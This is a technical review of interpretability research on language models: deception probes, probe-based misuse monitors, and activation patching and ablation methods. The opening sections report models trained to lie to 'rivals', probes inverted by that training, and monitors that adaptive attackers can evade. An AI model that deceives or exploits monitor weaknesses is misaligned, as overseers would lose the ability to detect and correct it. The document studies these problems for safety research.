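Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, ranking the truth almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information about truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones from rival conversations, so separating the two labels may not be the only reason for the improvement. The probe might also have been reading a copy of the number in the prompt. Mistral-7B, which was also trained on the game, did not produce an inverted probe. It learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the number was, and its ally-trained probe scored 0.969.

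A probe can pass ordinary validation and still fail on a different kind of conversation. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded prompts telling it to deceive rivals. Two probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies. When they were tested on conversations with rivals under one of the prompts, the probe retrained on that prompt's ally conversations scored 0.080, while the other, trained earlier on a different prompt, scored 0.986.

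Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains failures in other studies, such as Natarajan and colleagues' score of 0.374. But a score below 0.5 is not in itself evidence that a model has concealed information. Training a model can also make a probe on it unreliable.

### Falsehood, intent and persona

Part of the difficulty is that "deception" covers several things a probe might detect. Smith and colleagues distinguish saying something one believes to be false from strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model can also adopt a deceptive persona without trying to fool the person it is talking to. Detectors for the three should sometimes disagree:

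| Case | Known falsehood? | Intent to deceive? | Deceptive persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats an error it learned in training | No | No | No |
| It hides a fact by giving a true but misleading answer | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| It writes a lying character's lines in a novel | Debatable | No | Yes |
| Told to deceive, it gives the right answer | No | Unclear | Yes |

Many existing labels of deception are doubtful because the model may have been role-playing. In one test scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the US president asks whether classified documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described its posture and steady gaze, as if writing fiction. Under the benchmark's rules, this answer would count as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing in such scenarios, it nearly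 always stopped.

Smith and colleagues got a different result when the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise, so the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" wasn't a lie. They conclude that researchers don't yet have enough examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. Labelling is easy when a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, but a probe tested only on such cases might miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

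Mahadik and Skapars had small Llama models play eight deceptive personas, such as a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The resulting direction detected deception on datasets it had not been fitted to. Probes that used only the three main directions of variation among the personas also transferred better than ordinary probes in most cases.

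Al Zami and colleagues tested persona directions on lies about what a model knows, where a lie and an honest answer can have the same wording. In Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest answers all read "I do not know the answer." With the wording held fixed, their three main persona directions did no better than random directions can in Llama and Qwen. The directions had mostly been responding to the wording of denials.

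Al Zami and colleagues also built a knowledge direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They followed each question with the same scripted denials and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. It measures whether the model knows the answer, and therefore whether a denial is a lie, but not why the model lied.

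A direction that detects deception may not produce it. Bajwa and Poesio added their deception directions to Llama's activations. In unfamiliar scenarios, the difference-of-means direction made the model somewhat more likely to classify a transcript as deceptive, but its own replies hardly changed. Another model rated the deceptiveness of those replies from 1 to 10, and the ratings moved by at most 1.4 points.

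### Probes as monitors in deployed systems

The probes that Google and Anthropic say they have deployed are meant to detect harmful requests and content, not lies. This is easier than detecting lies, because experts can label a request by reading it and a second classifier can check whatever the probe flags.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe gives every token in the prompt a score and takes the average:

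score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

This fails on long prompts. In one of 900,000 tokens, ten suspicious tokens contribute about 0.001% of the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result:

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ ], with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

Here vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is a learned weight. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

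| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks, disguised as part of a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

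The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many users. Flash was slightly more accurate than the selected probe but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.38%, but the training cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues got better results by combining the two in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. None of their methods stopped attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor. These experiments informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini.

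Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block help with dangerous weapons. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger combination of probe and classifier. Anthropic's earlier system, which had no probe, increased computation by 23.7%. The new one increases it by about 1%, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked across many dangerous questions.

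## Causal tracing and activation patching

An explanation of a model's behaviour, unlike a misuse monitor, can rely only on information that the model uses. The erasure experiments in probing tested whether the model used information by removing a direction from the activations. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with one that the same model computed on another text. Its reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect.

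### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators between the text and the prediction. A mediator is something through which a cause has an indirect effect. For example, if a drug gives some patients a headache and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease, then the drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

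They measured gender bias by the ratio y = p(he) / p(she). After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and y was about 13.1. For any one neuron, changing "nurse" to "man" has three effects:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 ≈ 93

direct effect = y(man, with the neuron's value from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

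indirect effect = y(nurse, with the neuron's value from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

Researchers can run the same language model on two sentences and on mixtures of the two, whereas a doctor can't observe how the same patient would have done both with and without a drug.

Vig and colleagues also used attention weights as mediators, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, changing the weights of 10 heads had as large an effect as changing those of all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, so 10 well-chosen heads can match the total even though other heads also contribute to it.

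### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

The best-known application is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to know which activations matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The procedure needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations at every layer and token.
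2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and the model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation, at one layer and token, to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

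The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

TE = P_clean(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. Noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction from that position. At the last subject token, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

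They then tested the MLPs and the attention layers separately. Restoring the output of one MLP had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The peak at layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 retrieves the fact, since a restored residual stream includes everything that earlier layers have written to it. A further experiment narrowed this down. Meng and colleagues restored an activation but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. So the clean information from the lowest layers has to pass through MLPs further up before it can help. Freezing the attention layers instead made no such difference. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer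 MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. (Whether this tells anyone which layer to edit in order to change a fact is a separate question.)

Some prompts depart from the averages. For example, when the model names the company behind "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". Meng and colleagues also found the two sites in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in all four models it traced.

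### Activation patching on the Mary and John sentence

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching. More often, the corrupted run uses a second prompt instead of noise. Take these two:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The right answer is "Mary" for the first and "John" for the second. Suppose the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one head's output at the final "to" with its output from the clean run, and the logit difference rises to 1.5. (These numbers are illustrative, not measurements.) The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

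recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can also go above 1 when a patch overshoots, or below 0 when it pushes the model the wrong way. The researcher repeats the procedure for every head, layer or position of interest.

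The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, because otherwise an activation from one position would be patched into a position with a different role. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged prompts, therefore patched only prompts with replaced or misspelled words and excluded those with missing or extra words.

### The corrupted prompt sets the question

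A patch can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language. The Italian patch may miss factual recall altogether, because both versions require the same fact.

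They make the same point about the Mary and John task. The table adapts their examples to the sentence above, where the names occur in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer, and whether it is the first or second name | Components that represent either |
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer, which is still the first name | Components that represent which name it is, but not its position |
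| Mary, John, Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name, and the repetition | All components that deal with the names |

Other tasks also need carefully chosen changes to the prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count the letters in a word, and corrupts "The number of a's in apple is" by changing the word, the letter or both. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions, and changes either the right answer's letter label or its content.

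Noise doesn't allow this control, because it destroys all the information about the subject at once. It may also put the model in a state it would never reach on real text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly noticeable with matched prompts. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

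An experiment on GPT-2 small suggests why. Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call "name movers", copy "Mary" to the output. On clean prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. On matched prompts, they behave the same way but with the names switched. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the name movers divided their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the whole logit difference with matched prompts (1.04), but only half with noise (0.49). The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism itself as well as removing information.

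Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend matched prompts where possible, but they don't call results from noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper peak. Later work has often followed their advice. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which traces facts in a model without attention layers, swaps one subject for another ("Michael Jordan" for "Pelé") instead of adding noise.

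The result also depends on which tokens differ between the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", patching found at most one of the three name movers, but when they changed "Mary" and the first "John", nearly every version of the method found all three.

### Restoring and destroying

The patches described so far copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to see which of them restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Researchers can also insert corrupted activations into a clean run to see which of them break the answer, which is called noising even when no random noise is involved. The two directions often identify different components.

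Two components, A and B, might both feed into a third, C, which produces the answer. In an AND arrangement, C works only if both A and B are clean, while in an OR arrangement, either is enough.

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| A OR B | The answer returns | Nothing changes, because B still works |

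Restoring therefore misses A and B in the AND arrangement, and corrupting misses them in the OR arrangement. Both methods find C in both arrangements. Transformers can contain either arrangement. A later head that depends on an earlier head's output resembles an AND, while two heads that can each do the same job resemble an OR. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name only when the name movers are disabled.

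The same difference appears in the mathematics. Let Y(prompt, A) be the output when the model runs on one prompt with A set to its clean or corrupted value. The two experiments measure

restoring: Y(corrupted, A clean) − Y(corrupted, A corrupted)

corrupting: Y(clean, A clean) − Y(clean, A corrupted)

Activation patching can measure the effect of a component A by restoring A's clean activation in a corrupted run, or by corrupting A's activation in a clean run. Suppose the output is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If a right answer requires both A and another component (AND), restoring A has an effect of 0 and corrupting it has an effect of 1. If either component is enough (OR), the effects are 1 and 0. Meng and colleagues define the indirect effect as the effect of restoring A, while *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) defines it as the effect of corrupting A. The two are equal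 only when A's effect doesn't depend on the state of the rest of the model.

Researchers often say that restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient and that corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels its patching modes this way. But a component can pass the restoring test without being sufficient on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer.

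### Choosing a metric

Researchers can measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, or the KL divergence between the patched and clean outputs. The choice of metric can change which components appear to matter.

When patching results are measured in probability, the size of an effect depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 20% to 65%, but only from 0.2% to 1.5%. Because probability can't fall below zero, this metric can also miss components that suppress the right answer. With matched prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Head 11.10, one of the two heads that suppress the right name, scored −0.022, short of their detection threshold of about −0.027. When they replaced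 all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005 and they detected neither head. They detected both when they measured the logit difference instead.

The choice also affects Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the subject's last token is special. Zhang and Nanda divided the MLPs' total effect at that token by their total effect at the tokens in the middle of the subject:

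| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the last token mattered less than the middle ones. Restoring several layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did, also makes the peak more pronounced. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, so the result describes the whole window, not the layer at its centre. The evidence for a concentrated site of factual recall is therefore weaker than the original traces suggest, though these results don't rule one out.

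Zhang and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. But it can give false positives. In the illustrative example, the logit for "John" is 3 higher than the logit for "Mary" in the corrupted run. A patch that only damaged the model could bring this difference to 0, a recovery of 0.5, without restoring any information about Mary. Checking the two logits separately would show whether the logit for "Mary" had risen or the logit for "John" had only fallen.

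KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run, so it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy changes only when the top answer does, so it can miss a component that contributes a lot, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, as this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

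### What to put in an ablated component's place

Ablation measures what the model loses without a component, but something has to replace the missing output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the main options.

| Ablation | Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Later components may rely on the usual average |
| Mean | The component's average output over a set of texts | The average may be unlike any real output |
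| Resample | Its output on another text drawn at random | The result depends on the draw, so it needs averaging |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt | It tests only what differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | A constant chosen to do the least damage | It has to be found by optimisation |

Zero ablation is the simplest form of ablation and often the most disruptive. If a head always adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream, later layers may depend on that vector, and removing it can cause damage unrelated to the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with averages.

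Mean ablation removes only information that varies between the texts used for the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because a name occurs twice in every ordinary Mary and John sentence and averaging over those would preserve information about the repetition. They averaged within each sentence template to keep grammatical information. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers substituting outputs from another prompt, and cites an argument that both zeros and averages push activations too far from those the model could produce.

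A component's importance therefore always depends on what replaces its output. A head whose output barely changes between texts may look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation, and both results would be correct.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to everything that comes after it. The result can't show whether the head affects the output directly or by influencing other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. To test how a head h affects a particular receiver, such as a later head's query, they proceeded as follows:

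1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both.
2. They ran the original sentence again, giving h its output from the other sentence and holding every other head at its original output. The MLPs computed as usual.
3. They recorded what the receiver's value would be under these conditions.
4. They ran the original sentence once more, setting only the receiver to the recorded value. Everything after it computed as usual, and they measured the logit difference.

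When the receiver is the final residual stream, this measures the part of h's effect on the output that doesn't pass through any other head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the name movers) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four earlier heads that act through them. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

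Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a residual stream. Writing out its computation in full, with a separate label for each use of the input x, gives

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Each label corresponds to one path from input to output. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use f₀'s output, researchers set x₃ to a different input and leave the other three alone. If the claim is right, the network's output won't change. For a claim that is only partly right, they calculate

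proportion explained = 1 − (average change when the supposedly unimportant paths get another input) / (average change when all paths under study do)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. On that account, an induction head's query and value depend directly on the tokens at their own positions, and its key depends on a previous-token head. On ordinary web text, these paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. A revised account, which included first-layer heads that attend to the current token and pass on information about it, explained 48.6%. The measure is strict because it counts every change in the loss on an individual token as unexplained, even if the changes would cancel out on average. Even so, the mechanism is evidently more complicated on real text than it appears on repeated random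 tokens.

### Controls for ablating a single head

Zeroing one attention head and measuring the loss is probably the simplest causal experiment on a transformer. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues (2019) introduced the method and found that most of BERT's 144 heads contributed little. Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that such an experiment can easily go wrong.

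The first problem is that code meant to ablate one head may zero the wrong numbers. GPT-2 small places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side, 64 numbers each, and multiplies all 768 by a single output matrix. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before this multiplication removes that head, but zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers after it removes a mixture of every head's contribution. Huang found the second version in an existing program that was supposed to ablate one head.

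To see how much this mattered, Huang gave GPT-2 small four unrelated words followed by the first three again, so that the correct next word was the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects under the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and no head was among the five most important in both.

The second problem is that accuracy can stay the same even when an ablation affects the model. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the examples in a separate addition task. Its accuracy on addition was already zero, so it couldn't fall further if an ablation made the model worse. On the copying task, removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which can reflect both kinds of change.

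Even then, some of the 144 heads will rank highest by chance. Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, then measured those heads again on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

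The evidence that the five heads matter specifically for copying was less clear. Their advantage on copying over addition was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and even less so in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, however, the same test favoured the chosen heads (p = 0.001).

Another reason not to call these heads the copying mechanism is that three of the five are in GPT-2 small's first layer, where an induction head of the usual kind can't form. They may supply something that copying needs, or their removal may disrupt the model more generally. Huang claims only that ablating them has a larger effect than ablating comparable heads. The study used zero ablation throughout, so part of that effect could come from the unnatural zeros.

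### What a patching effect licenses

If the recovery of 0.75 in the Mary and John example were a real result, it would show that, on these sentences, giving the head its output from the clean prompt while everything else starts from the corrupted prompt closes three quarters of the gap in logit difference. Neither an attention map nor a probe's accuracy could support this causal claim. But the result would not show that the rest of the model supplies the remaining quarter, because in an OR arrangement a second head could also have a recovery of 0.75.

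The number also does not show what the head computes. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, finding which parts of the network a behaviour depends on is a different problem from finding what those parts do. The head might carry Mary's name, the position of her name, or the fact that John's name occurs twice. Tests with other corrupted prompts can distinguish these possibilities, but each result applies only to the kind of text tested.

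A score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the component may still be essential. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss a component that makes the model answer with a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

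For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend different prompts at different stages. Pairs that differ in one respect are best for exploring because they help identify what each component tracks. To check a finished hypothesis, researchers should use prompts that vary in every respect the hypothesis covers, corrupt all the components it leaves out, and see whether the model can still do the task.

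## Why a patching result can mislead

Researchers can draw a wrong conclusion from a patching experiment even when the prompts are well matched, the metric is sensible and the code is correct. They usually go wrong when they move from observing that a patch changed the output to claiming where the model stores a fact, how much a component matters, or how the model normally works.

### Finding a fact and editing it

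If causal tracing shows where a model recalls a fact, that seems the obvious place to change it. Meng and colleagues chose the layer for their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this basis. ROME changes the second weight matrix, W, of a single MLP layer:

W′ = W + a bᵀ, with a and b chosen so that W′k = v

Here k is the layer's typical pattern of neuron activations for the subject, say "Eiffel Tower", and v is an output that makes the model give the new answer, say "Rome". Many pairs of a and b satisfy this condition, and ROME uses the pair that should change the layer's other outputs least.

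Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the reasoning fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs, and then used ROME at nine different layers to replace the right answer with a false one. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

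rewrite score = [p_after(false) − p_before(false)] / [1 − p_before(false)]

Edits at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, scored 99% on average, although tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero in most layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

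Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained much less (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a subject with noise added, which is the input that tracing uses.

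This doesn't refute causal tracing, which identifies the activations that carry the information needed to restore the right answer, while editing tests where a change to the weights can override it. Information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues favour this explanation. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME also works better on average at that token than at others.

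The result is a bigger problem for a common check on localisation, in which researchers edit the component that a method has identified and see whether the behaviour changes. If edits elsewhere work just as well, a successful edit to the identified component is no evidence that the method found the right place.

### Self-repair

A small effect from ablation can be just as misleading. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and recompute all later layers.

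On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was gone. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

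Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They defined it as

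self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Researchers have found this effect, called self-repair, in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

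Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The divisor then falls to S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

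Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.50, even though the outputs of later components are unchanged. By a rough measure, normalisation compensated for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but the part due to normalisation looks like a side effect of the ablation.

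MLP neurons also help compensate for an ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation, but they differ between prompts.

The backup heads may not serve only as backups either. On ordinary text they sometimes copy names even when the name movers are intact, and in the Mary and John task they start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both kinds of head may respond to a signal that a name is needed, with the earlier heads usually handling it first. But this can't hold for every head, because Rushing and Nanda report, as an informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups.

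Self-repair may also affect experiments that alter attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" when the word "Aunt" comes up again. To stop the model from answering "Sally", the researchers had to suppress a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the keys of roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, suppressing it in fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that, without freezing, other heads compensated for the altered ones by starting to attend to "Sally", but they haven't studied this in detail.

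Partial cancellation also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar in its place.

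They caution that this last response may have a separate cause. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so it can't cause GPT-2 small's backup heads. But in models that do show it, a single layer's output is a poor guide to what later layers receive.

A small total effect shows that the model can produce a similar output without a component. The component may still contribute a lot in a normal run, and holding later components fixed, as path patching does, helps to measure that contribution.

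Circuit searches can still work despite a good deal of self-repair, because they only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out even when self-repair greatly reduces their measured effects. A search is more likely to miss components of borderline importance, or components whose effects are completely repaired on a narrow task.

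### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Self-repair can hide a component's importance, but patching can also make an unimportant component look important, especially when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole head or layer.

They have good reason to try, since a component usually carries many features at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by optimisation. For the Mary and John task it works roughly like this:

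1. Researchers choose a variable that the model may compute, such as whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence.
2. They pair prompts A and B, and work out what the answer to B should be if this variable had its value from A.
3. They patch B's activation along a direction v of length 1, and leave the rest of the activation alone: h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v
4. They adjust v by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the patched model gives the expected answers as often as possible.

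DAS can also learn a subspace with several dimensions. Researchers originally had to choose the number of dimensions, but the Boundless DAS variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

The search rewards only the right output, and there is more than one way to get it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but no later component reads it. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on every prompt. Let h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and patch from A into B:

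| Direction | Patched activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | None, because no later component reads the first number |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | None, because the second number is 0 on both prompts |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | The output changes |

In the last row, v·h_A − v·h_B is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to h_B. The difference between the prompts comes from the second number, which the model never uses on real prompts, but the patch turns it into a change in the first number, which the model does use. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that v represents the variable.

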